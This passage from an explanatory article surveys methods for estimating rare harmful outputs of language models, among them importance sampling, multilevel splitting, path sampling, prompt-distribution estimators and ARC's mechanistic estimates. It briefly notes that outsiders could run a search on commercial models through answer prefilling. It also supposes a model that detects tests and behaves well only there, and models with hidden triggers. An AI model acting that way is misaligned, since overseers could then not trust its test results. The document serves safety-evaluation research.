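In the last row of the table, the estimate took about 59 times as much computation with training as with plain sampling, so there is no reason to train a proposal for an event that turns up once in 400 attempts. The middle rows are more worrying for safety testing, because a harmful answer can take many more forms than three words can. Requiring three common words instead of one rare one cut the gain from more than a thousandfold to 35-fold. Allowing the words in any order cut it again, since the copy then has to cover every order in the right proportions. Part of the difference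 arises because these events are also less rare.

The gains were generally smaller for Gemma 2 than for GPT-2, and the errors were larger. For tokens in the same probability range, Gemma 2 needed 1,445 samples after training, compared with 349 for GPT-2. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2's larger vocabulary may partly explain this. Two models are too few to show how well the method would work on one with hundreds of billions of parameters.

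Several variations failed. Copies that could change only a fixed list of numbers added to the logits or activations lost more of their advantage as the required accuracy rose. Penalising divergence on the original model's texts didn't work, because those texts hardly ever contain the event. Applying the penalty only to hits did worse, because it left the early steps of training without a penalty. When the researchers dropped the surrogate's gradient and trained the copy to repeat its highest-scoring texts, the copy concentrated on those texts and gave estimates that were far too low.

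The token events may also be easier to measure than they look. Many of the rarest tokens in GPT-2 are scraps such as "externalToEVA" and "RandomRedditor", and several of these have almost the same probability, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. They probably appeared so seldom in training that the model assigns them all a similar tiny probability in nearly every context. This is close to the three-token example, where raising "b" by the same amount everywhere was already a good proposal.

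All of these events had a surrogate that matched them well. Yang and colleagues also ran a small test with surrogates that matched less well. They took a copy trained to produce one token and used it to estimate related events, in which another token could appear instead or had to appear as well. The error grew as the events differed more from what the copy was trained for. For a real failure, such as an agent deleting important data, someone would have to design the surrogate without knowing all the ways the failure can happen, and they would have no reference value to show which ones the design had missed.

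## How do step-by-step searches reach outputs that plain sampling misses?

Iterative Unalignment trains a copy of the model until a single sample is likely to produce the event. Step-by-step searches can work without changing the model's weights. They reach a very improbable output through a series of fairly likely steps, using a score to identify which texts have come closer to the event. The score can rate a finished answer, for example by how hard it is to read, or an unfinished one, for example by how likely it is to become harmful.

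### Splitting one in a million into six steps

Suppose every answer has a score, and the event is a score of at least 60. One answer in ten reaches 10, one in ten of those reaches 20, and so on up to 60. An answer that reaches 60 has also reached every lower level, so

P(score ≥ 60) = P(≥ 10) · P(≥ 20 | ≥ 10) · … · P(≥ 60 | ≥ 50) = 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶

Multilevel splitting estimates each factor separately and multiplies the results. An estimate of a factor q from n independent samples has a relative variance of (1 − q)/(qn). When the errors are small, these relative variances add up. For six factors of 0.1, the total is 6 × 9/n, or 54/n. A standard error of 10% then requires 5,400 samples per level, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of levels.

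| Levels | Probability of each step | Samples per level | Total samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 100 million | 100 million |
| 2 | 0.001 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 29,700 | 89,100 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 5,400 | 32,400 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 40,000 |

*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) notes that, for a given number of levels, the variance is smallest when all the steps are equally likely. Using steps of 0.01 and 0.0001 instead of two steps of 0.001 would take about five times as many samples. The number of samples needed also grows slowly as events become rarer. Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹² takes about 130,000 samples with 12 levels of 0.1, while plain sampling would need 10¹⁴.

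The difficult part is drawing samples that have already passed a level. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes an adaptive method that also chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw a population of samples and score them.
2. Set the next level from the scores, for example at the score that the top 10% reach.
3. Discard the samples below that level and copy the survivors until the population is back to its original size.
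4. Change the copies at random, in a way that keeps them above the level and preserves the right relative frequencies.
5. Repeat until the level reaches the target, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved that the estimate is right on average, even though the method chooses its levels from the same samples it uses for the estimate. The result holds however many samples the method discards per round, but the proof assumes that the fourth step produces perfect, independent replacements.

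With text, the copies usually still have something in common with the survivors they came from. If each copy took 20 random changes to become different enough, the example would need about 650,000 samples instead of 32,400, which is still about 150 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

### Paths and jumps

Whether splitting helps depends on how the small probability arises. In an earlier example, a behaviour required the right choice between two equally likely tokens at each of 20 steps. A search could treat each step as a level, starting with 2,000 texts, discarding the half that choose wrongly at each step, and copying the rest to restore the number. This would estimate the behaviour's probability with a relative standard error of about 10%, using about 40,000 token choices. Plain sampling would need about 200 million for the same precision, even if it abandoned each text at the first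 wrong token.

The other example was a model that begins its answer with "Sure" instead of "I" one time in a million. Splitting doesn't help because there are no intermediate steps between the two. The softmax gives the small probability directly, so it is easier to set "Sure" as the first word, sample the rest of the answer, and multiply the share of harmful answers by one in a million. But this only works if people already know which word matters.

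### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the same idea to unfinished texts, called particles. It extends every particle by a token, weights each one, and then resamples, drawing a new population in which heavy particles appear several times and light ones tend to disappear. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) points out that adaptive splitting is a kind of sequential Monte Carlo.

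The method can correct the distortion that masks cause. In the earlier example, the mask allowed only the answers "No" and "I agree", and it made "I agree" far too common. Suppose 1,000 particles start under that mask. About 100 write "No" and 900 write "I". The 900 must continue with "agree", which the model would choose only 1% of the time without the mask, so each gets a weight of 0.01. The others keep a weight of 1, so the total weight is 100 + 9 = 109. Resampling in proportion to the weights gives about 917 particles with "No" and 83 with "I agree", which are the right proportions. The average weight, 0.109, also estimates the probability that the model gives an allowed answer without the mask.

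According to Dorman and colleagues, Lew and colleagues (2023) and Loula and colleagues (2025) used sequential Monte Carlo to generate text under constraints. Both studies aimed to produce good samples that meet the constraints, but the method's sample weights can also be used to measure how rare such text is.

In the example, the method started 900 of its 1,000 particles with "I", and they lost 99% of their weight one step later. It would have done better with an early estimate showing that "I" seldom leads to an allowed answer.

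### Why a perfect look-ahead contains the answer

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, provide this warning with a "twist function", which scores each unfinished text by its prospects. The particles then follow the model's probability of the text so far multiplied by its twist. If the event is either present or absent, the best possible twist is the probability that the text will end up in the event:

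g(text so far) = P(event | text so far)

In the example, g is 1 after "No" and 0.01 after "I". Multiplying these values by the model's probabilities for the two words, 10% and 90%, gives 0.1 and 0.009. The particles should therefore start with "No" 91.7% of the time (0.1/0.109), which gives them the right proportions from the first step.

To calculate g in general, we can work backwards from the end of the text. For a finished text, g is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. For an unfinished one, it is an average over the next token:

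g(text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far) · g(text so far + next token)

The previous section's model writes three tokens, each "b" with probability 0.001, and the event is that "b" appears at least once. Here g is the probability of the event given the tokens so far. After any "b", g is 1. After two tokens without a "b", it is 0.001. After one token that isn't "b", it is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.001999, and at the start it is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001999 = 0.002997. The best probability of writing "b" first is therefore 0.001/0.002997, or 0.334, the same as in the ideal proposal for importance sampling.

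The perfect look-ahead function's value at the start, 0.002997, is the probability of the event, so anyone who had the function could read off the answer without sampling. But computing the function is as hard as the original problem. Yang and colleagues note that even for ten tokens from GPT-2 Small, it requires summing over about 10⁴⁷ possible texts.

An approximate function can still be useful because the weights correct for its errors on average. Zhao and colleagues train such a function. Yang and colleagues object that when an event is either present or absent, this training needs examples of the event, which are hard to find if it is rare.

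Yang and colleagues tried a version that needs no examples. For each unfinished text, they sampled 20 continuations of two tokens and scored the text by how likely the target token was along the way. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling. Repeated resampling had left copies of just a few high-scoring beginnings, so the particles no longer covered the different ways the token could appear. The result is weak evidence about trained look-ahead functions, which might have recognised more of the promising beginnings.

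### Cutting and regrowing a finished text

Dorman and colleagues search among complete texts instead. Their method, transition path sampling, comes from the simulation of molecules. It starts with an ordinary completion and repeats three steps:

1. Cut the completion at a random position and discard everything after the cut.
2. Let the model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new version or go back to the old one, depending on their scores.

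If every new version were accepted, the method would produce ordinary samples from the model. The third step shifts them towards high scores. Its target is an exponentially tilted version of the model's distribution:

tilted probability of y = p(y) · exp(b · s(y)) / Z

Here s(y) is the score, b is the strength of the bias, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative b favours low scores. This is the same formula as the optimum of reward training, with the score as the reward and b in place of 1/β, but here the model isn't trained.

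For completions of equal length, the method accepts the new version with probability

min(1, exp(b · [new score − old score]))

The search always accepts a new ending with a higher score. With b = 1, it accepts a drop of one point 37% of the time and a drop of five points 0.7% of the time. The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule, because the target includes the probability of the new ending and the model generates that ending with the same probability.

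The search needs only text and scores. Outsiders could therefore use it on a commercial model without its weights or token probabilities, if the service lets them supply the beginning of an answer and have the model continue it.

The accepted texts follow the tilted distribution, so the last step is to convert their frequencies back to probabilities under the original model. Suppose plain sampling finds a score of 8 in one text in 100,000 and never finds a 12, while a run with b = 2 finds 12 three times as often as 8. The bias has multiplied the ratio of 12s to 8s by exp(2 × (12 − 8)), or about 2,980. Under the original model, a 12 is therefore about a thousandth as common as an 8, which gives it a probability of about 10⁻⁸.

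Dorman and colleagues make all such comparisons at once, using runs with many different biases and a standard method from chemistry called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. The method treats all the samples as draws from one large mixture and solves for the unknown values of Z together. The runs must overlap in score. If one run produced only scores below 8 and the next only scores above 10, there would be no shared range of scores to connect them.

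### Results for a small story model

The model was TinyStories-8M, the small writer of children's stories, with its prompt about a rhinoceros and completions of 100 tokens. One score was the log probability of the completion. The other was the readability formula, which estimates the level of education a reader needs:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

A score of 1 suits children of five or six, and 14 suits university students. Dorman and colleagues capped the score at 15.

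For each score, they ran the search with ten strengths of bias in each direction, increasing the strength gradually so that each stage started from texts close to its target. This produced about 8 million completions. Since each step regrows half of the text on average, the search took about 4 × 10⁸ tokens. They added 200,000 plain samples to these completions and compared the combined set with 4.2 million plain samples, which took about as many tokens.

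Plain sampling left many bars in the tails of the histogram empty. The combined runs filled them, down to probabilities several orders of magnitude lower, and produced texts with readability scores well beyond those in the training data. In a summary for general readers, Dorman and colleagues say that 8 million generations were enough to study properties they estimate to occur once in a hundred trillion samples. Finding one such text by plain sampling would take about 10¹⁶ tokens on average, or ten months of output at Google's reported rate for Gemini. On four other prompts, the search also reached further into the tails than plain sampling in nearly every case.

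Dorman and colleagues measured the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random selections of their independent runs and recalculating the histogram for each. In the tails, the resulting 96% intervals were much narrower, relative to the estimate, than those from plain sampling. They also compared the full results with those from the first half of each run. Most estimates changed little, but some in the tails changed by nearly their own size. They conclude that these tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude and that longer runs would help more than additional ones.

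As with importance sampling, neither check can detect a kind of text that every run missed. Yang and colleagues point out that nobody has independently verified the results in the deep tails, because the only method to compare against is plain sampling, which finds nothing there.

### Why a run can get stuck

A biased run changes the beginning of a text very slowly. To replace any of the first five tokens of a 100-token text, the run has to cut the text at one of those tokens, and the model then rewrites nearly everything. The new version will probably have an ordinary score. If the old score was 15, the new one is 3 and b = 1, the chance of accepting the new version is e⁻¹², or about six in a million.

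The runs that favoured unreadable text often got stuck in this way on repetitive completions, such as the one that repeats "ru". The formula counts a long string of "ru" as a single word and so gives it a very high score, and a new ending is likely to continue the repetition. Dorman and colleagues found that capping the score helped.

Several other remedies have been suggested. Runs with different biases could occasionally exchange texts to give a stuck run a fresh start. A model that can fill gaps could rewrite the beginning of a text while keeping its end. The new endings could also come from a fine-tuned model or a modified prompt, although the acceptance rule would then need both models' probabilities.

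The repetitive texts also gave them an idea for a filter. In the texts from the biased runs, very high readability scores often came with many immediately repeated tokens. The readability score requires whole sentences, but a program can count repeats with little computation while the model is still writing, so the count could serve as an early warning of a very high score.

### A test on events with known probabilities

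Yang and colleagues tested the cut-and-regrow search on five of their token events, whose probabilities they knew from the first-hit estimator. GPT-2 Small generated the ten-token texts. For the score, they used the target token's average log probability, which is the surrogate from Iterative Unalignment.

| Token | True probability | Hits in the search | Search estimate | Iterative Unalignment estimate |
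|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.10% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| "atten" | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007% | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "iminary" | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "sembly" | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| "soDeliveryDate" | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The search did well on the two most common events and found no hits for the other three. Iterative Unalignment got within a factor of 1.6 of every true value. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing texts locally makes it hard to discover isolated ways for an event to happen. The standard check, which compares independent runs, can miss this problem because runs that have all failed to find the event may agree perfectly.

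The test conditions partly explain the failure. The search evaluated 128,000 texts per event, which Yang and colleagues report took 1.38 times as much computing as Iterative Unalignment, including that method's training. They used the same ten biases, from 0.1 to 1, for every event without tuning them. These biases were weak, since the search produced "mere" only 1.7 times as often as plain sampling would and "atten" about six times as often. Even at six times the plain-sampling rate, the search would be expected to produce "iminary" only about 1.4 times in 128,000 texts, so finding none isn't surprising.

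The score may have been part of the problem too. Because it can rise without the token appearing, a search can find places where the token is more likely and still need an unlikely draw to produce it. A stronger bias might have found more hits, but nobody has shown that it would reach outputs as rare as one in 100 million. The test is also weak evidence about events such as unreadable text, where the score rises gradually and a high score is itself the event.

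### When the event is only present or absent

Many failures, such as an agent deleting important data, either happen or don't, so they have no natural graded score. If the score is just 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, a splitting method has no intermediate levels, and its first step must reach the event itself. In the cut-and-regrow search, every text without the event has the same score, so the search accepts every change among these texts and finds a hit only by luck. With a strong bias, it then hardly ever returns to texts without the event. Dorman and colleagues therefore advise against biasing on a yes-or-no property and suggest a substitute that varies more smoothly, such as the number of words that suggest unsafe content.

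A judge that gives graded scores can also provide levels. For example, the judge that Angell and colleagues used has two levels, 0.25 and 0.5, between a score of 0 and the threshold for harm. If the levels were evenly spaced in probability, a search for a one-in-a-billion output could take three steps, each with a probability of one in a thousand, and would need about 900,000 samples instead of 100 billion. But if nearly all of a well-trained model's answers score 0, the first step, from 0 to 0.25, accounts for most of the improbability.

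A search can also use the model's internal activations to measure progress. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) does this in a method related to splitting. For an event with a probability of around one in 10,000, which plain sampling can still measure, estimates based on different layers included values from 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.29 × 10⁻⁴. For most of these layer choices, the reported spread was larger than the estimate itself.

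A search guided by a substitute score can also miss part of the event, as importance sampling with a surrogate can. Suppose half of an event's probability comes from answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. A step-by-step search that uses a count of suspicious words as its score will discard most of these answers before they comply. If it keeps one in 10,000 of them, a run with 1,000 particles will usually lose them all and estimate about half the true probability.

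## How is a failure estimated when only rare inputs trigger it?

So far the prompt has been fixed and the sampled tokens have been random, but the prompt can be random too. With greedy decoding, each prompt has exactly one answer, so the uncertainty is in which prompts people will send. The probability of a failure is then the total probability of the prompts that trigger it.

Full support no longer guarantees that the probability of failure across all prompts is above zero, because each prompt either triggers the failure or doesn't. For example, a token that can never rank first will never appear, whatever the prompt. A tester who has seen no failures therefore can't tell from full support whether the probability is small or zero.

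Triggers that are rare in tests still matter because people who try to jailbreak a model look for prompts that would almost never come up by chance.

### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several ways of estimating such probabilities. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. Each prompt had 21 to 34 tokens, and they estimated the probability that a particular target token would rank first as the next token.

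The prompts came from eight distributions, each of which drew tokens independently. One produced hexadecimal digits, another English words in random order, and a third "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation.

To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, though for hexadecimal digits, two of the models had fewer than 256 such tokens. Each method could run the model about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. With that many plain samples, the chance of seeing the target at least once is 48% if its probability is 10⁻⁵ and 0.7% if it is 10⁻⁷.

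### Searching for prompts that trigger the event

Importance sampling works for prompts as well as answers. It draws prompts from a proposal distribution that makes the event common, then weights the samples to correct for the change. Wu and Hilton build the proposal using the gradient of the target's logit. For a given prompt, the gradient gives a rough estimate of how much that logit would change if the token at any position were replaced with any other token.

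Their simpler method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), adjusts each position separately:

1. Draw 256 prompts from the current proposal, which at first is the original distribution.
2. Average the gradients over these prompts and, with declining weight, over earlier batches. This gives every token a score s for every position.
3. Make each token's new probability in that position proportional to p · exp(s/T), where p is its original probability and T controls the strength of the change.
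4. Repeat for 256 batches, and average the weighted hits from all of them.

With T = 1, a token that scores 2 points more than another becomes 7.4 times more likely relative to it.

ITGIS can't represent combinations of tokens. Suppose the target ranks first only when the last two tokens of the prompt are identical, and all tokens are equally common. Then every token in either position is equally good on average, so the scores are all equal and the proposal doesn't change.

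Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this problem by scoring whole prompts. Its proposal distribution is proportional to p(x) · exp(target logit/T), where p(x) is the original probability of the prompt x. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through prompts. At each step, it picks a random position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the new prompt by a rule that makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to their probability under the proposal distribution. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks at once, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and used the next 2,048.

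This resembles the cut-and-regrow search for rare answers, but a walk through prompts can change an early token without rewriting everything after it. The walk takes its suggestions from an algorithm other researchers designed to find jailbreaks. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of searching for bad prompts can be used as an importance sampler if the weights can be computed.

### Extrapolating from ordinary prompts

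The other two methods run the model on ordinary prompts and extrapolate from its activations, so they don't need any prompt that triggers the event.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit on each prompt. It then treats this difference as normally distributed and calculates how often it would reach zero. If the difference averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations from the average, and the probability of reaching it is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Such estimates are sensitive to small errors in the standard deviation, since a value of 2.2 instead of 2 would make the result almost ten times higher. In the experiments, Wu and Hilton used a similar formula with parameters fitted to the known probabilities, and they regard the method as a simple baseline.

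Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the final hidden state for each prompt, from which the model computes its logits, and splits it into two parts. Part a is how far the state extends in one chosen direction, and part b is everything else. To choose the direction, QLD finds the smallest change from the average state that would make the target rank first, with size measured relative to how much the states normally vary.

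QLD then assumes that the two parts are independent, so that any a could have occurred with any b. It combines every a from n real states with every b to build n² synthetic states, and estimates the probability as the share of these in which the target ranks first. With n = 65,536, there are 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the prompts used to compute the true probabilities. For a given b, the values of a that put the target first form a single interval, so a program can sort the a's and count how many lie inside instead of checking every combination.

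For example, suppose the target ranks first only when a and b both take unusual values, each with a probability of one in 10,000. If they are independent, the event has a probability of 10⁻⁸. Among 65,536 prompts, an average of about 6.6 have an unusual a and as many have an unusual b, but almost certainly none has both. Pairing every a with every b gives about 43 hits among 4.3 billion pairs, which matches the true probability of 10⁻⁸.

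The independence assumption can fail even though Wu and Hilton choose the split so that a and b are uncorrelated, because correlation only measures linear relationships. If an unusual a always ruled out an unusual b, the event would never happen, but QLD would still estimate its probability as 10⁻⁸.

The benefit also depends on how evenly the event is split between the two parts. With an even split, QLD needs roughly 1/√P samples to detect an event of probability P, or 10,000 for P = 10⁻⁸. If only one part matters, QLD needs about 100 million samples for the same P, as many as plain sampling.

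### How the four methods compared

Squared error is a poor way to judge these estimates. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ has a tiny squared error although it is a thousand times too high. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss instead, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability P to the estimate E:

loss = P/E − ln(P/E) − 1

The loss is zero for a correct estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. It is also a proper scoring rule, so reporting one's actual best estimate gives the lowest expected loss. Someone who thinks that 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ are equally likely minimizes their expected loss by reporting the mean of the two, about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

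An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, and the search methods often returned zero because they found no trigger. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced every estimate E with aEᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method and distribution. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions after this adjustment. The first row shows the loss when every token gets the same estimate, which is about the best plain sampling can do with this budget.

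| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Searching for triggers worked better than extrapolating, and of the extrapolation methods, QLD was clearly better than GLD. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. But none of the methods is precise. Even MHIS's loss on the largest model is about the same as if every estimate were ten times too high.

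The results also varied with the type of prompt. On the 4-layer model, MHIS had the lower loss for prompts such as "A for American R for Return", at 0.55 compared with 2.30 for ITGIS. ITGIS did better on Spanish words, with a loss of 1.66 compared with 2.19 for MHIS.

When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its loss fell at first but levelled off above the losses of the search methods. They blame the independence assumption, because an uneven split would matter less as samples were added.

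### Triggers too hard to find

Wu and Hilton still want methods that don't need an example of a triggering input, because some triggers may be impossible to find. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit value that nobody knows how to reverse. No feasible search could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives an easy estimate of that output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

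A less extreme version would be a model that fails whenever the hash of the prompt begins with 40 zero bits. The probability that a given prompt triggers the failure is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. A service that answered 10¹³ different prompts a month would have about nine failures, but no search for them would do better than trying prompts at random.

A case they call particularly challenging is a model that looks for signs that it is being tested and behaves well only in tests. A tester could define a prompt distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to any input the model might receive in use. With a good estimator, the tester could then find out whether the model would ever do something catastrophic, even without being able to write a convincing imitation of real use.

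Developers can also use an estimate to guide training. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, they can adjust the weights to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad prompts and training on them, which developers already do and call adversarial training. With extrapolation, they might be able to make a failure rarer without finding an example of it.

The experiments are much simpler than real use. Their prompts consist of independent tokens, unlike real prompts, and they look for a single unwanted token, which a filter could easily block. The failures that worry people involve long answers or series of actions.

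### Splitting hidden states instead of text

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more likely steps, and it requires small random changes to its samples. Webb and colleagues used it in 2019 on image classifiers, whose input images can be changed very slightly. Text is harder to change slightly because a token can only be swapped for a different token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu) therefore applies splitting to the final hidden state, whose numbers can change by any amount.

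The method takes the hidden states from 65,536 random prompts and rescales them so that they vary about equally in every direction. It then fits a smooth distribution to them, in which every coordinate is independent and extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. A state's score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero.

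From there, the method follows the adaptive splitting procedure described earlier, using 2,000 states and keeping the top 40% at each level. It moves each copy by 900 small random steps and rejects any step that would lower the score below the current level or make the states drift away from the fitted distribution. With 40% surviving each level, it takes about 20 levels to reach a probability of 10⁻⁸.

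This search doesn't require finding a prompt that triggers the event, so it works even when no such prompt can be found. But without a prompt, it may count hidden states that no text could produce. It estimates the event's probability under the fitted distribution, and the estimate is right only if that distribution matches the real one far out in the tails.

Parulekar and Liu tested how much the fit matters by varying the tails of the fitted distribution. They used the 2-layer model, 12 target tokens and the hardest prompts, which were made of hexadecimal digits. With a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low. That share fell to 8% with their usual setting and to zero with even heavier tails. The choice of tails mattered much less for two other kinds of prompt.

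### When the ranking depends on the cost of a mistake

Adjusting the estimates before scoring them, as Wu and Hilton did, requires the true probabilities. In a real safety test, nobody has them. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that needs no adjustment because it stays finite for an estimate of zero:

loss = ∫ (t − P) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = P to t = E

The integral adds up a penalty for every probability t between the truth and the estimate. The factor (t + ε)^(−α) is largest near zero, so a higher α penalizes underestimates more. The small constant ε keeps that factor finite. Multiplying the result by P^(α−2) gives the same relative error about the same penalty for rare and very rare events. With ε = 0, setting α to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and setting it to 0 gives half the squared error before that multiplication. At α = 1.5, an estimate that is ten times too high gets the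 same penalty as one that is ten times too low.

The next table shows what different mistakes cost when the true probability is 10⁻⁸, using their values of ε.

| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 16 | 3.6 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too low | 16 | 94 |
| Zero | 103 | 30,300 |

They ran splitting and three of the earlier methods on the same eight distributions. The average losses were:

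| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

When the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, splitting has the lowest loss on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and roughly ties with QLD on the 2-layer model. When it penalizes underestimates more, QLD has the lowest loss on all three models. QLD's estimates are usually too high, especially for the rarest events, but α = 2 penalizes overestimates only lightly. Splitting's estimates are closer to the true values on average, but some are far too low. On the 2-layer model, hexadecimal prompts account for about 93% of splitting's loss at α = 2.

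The search methods did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison but are now far behind. Much of the change comes from dropping the adjustment, which had replaced their zero estimates with a sensible small number. Parulekar and Liu also improved QLD's results by fixing a bug in its public code.

Someone checking for a catastrophe might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate the probability of failure. Splitting might be preferable for deciding which of a thousand possible failures to investigate, because false alarms would waste effort, but it takes roughly 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD.

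Splitting's lead at α = 1.5 is less certain than it looks in the table, because the "true" probabilities are themselves estimates. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs about four times in 2³² prompts, so its estimated probability has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently. But it still led on all three models for tokens that occurred 50 to 199 times, which are still rare but have more reliable counts.

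### Estimates that run no samples

QLD and splitting avoid searching for a trigger, but both still use ordinary prompts to learn what hidden states look like. In the example of the hash that begins with 40 zeros, those prompts might show no trace of the failure. To get the right answer, an estimator would have to determine from the weights that the model computes a hash and what the model does with the result.

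The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since concentrated on estimates of this kind. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the potential gain with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition has a probability of one in a million, and the model's structure shows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing a catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

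The idea is the same as in QLD, except that the independence has to follow from how the model works. The Center calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it is deduced from the network's structure instead of generalised from examples. Suppose a function returns 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries, while a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average of zero. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those hundred inputs as 1s until the function's structure gave a reason to expect the same from the others.

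The Center conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling, on average and with the same amount of computation, if the estimator receives a suitable explanation of the network. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The explanation may be as long as the network and needn't make sense to a person. The conjecture is bold because it would imply, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

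For practical use, someone also has to find the explanation. The Center hopes a program could build it up during training, using about as much compute as the training does.

The clearest success so far is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its method computes how each layer changes the distribution of the values passing through it. For example, many networks contain units that replace negative values with zero. If such a unit's input is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 21,000 draws to estimate that average with a standard error of 1% of its value.

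After a few layers, the distributions are no longer normal, so the method also tracks cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the means and covariances. The higher cumulants are zero for a normal distribution and describe how far the actual distribution departs from normal. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. In tests on networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error for the same amount of computation with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth with four. With eight, the most detailed version did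 worse than sampling.

To test rare events, they replaced the last activation function with one that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 plain samples. Its typical error was below 30% for probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶, where 5,695 samples would include a rare event only about 1% of the time. It outperformed all the methods they compared it with down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

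The Center wants to train models against such estimates, so that a developer could make a catastrophic failure rarer without ever having seen it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which describes the Center's plans, presents this as the main advantage over testing a model from outside. In a first experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one by lowering its estimated error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples.

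They suspect that the method becomes less accurate as training gives the weights structure, since its guarantees hold only for random weights. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step, which would extend the method to trained networks, has yet to be done. A hidden trigger would be part of the structure learned in training, so these estimates can't yet detect one in a real language model.

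## What does a safety test without failures say about deployment?

Until mechanistic estimates work on real language models, developers have to rely on tests. A model often answers thousands of test prompts without failing. This puts an upper limit on how often it will fail in use, but a weaker one than people might expect.

### What zero failures rule out

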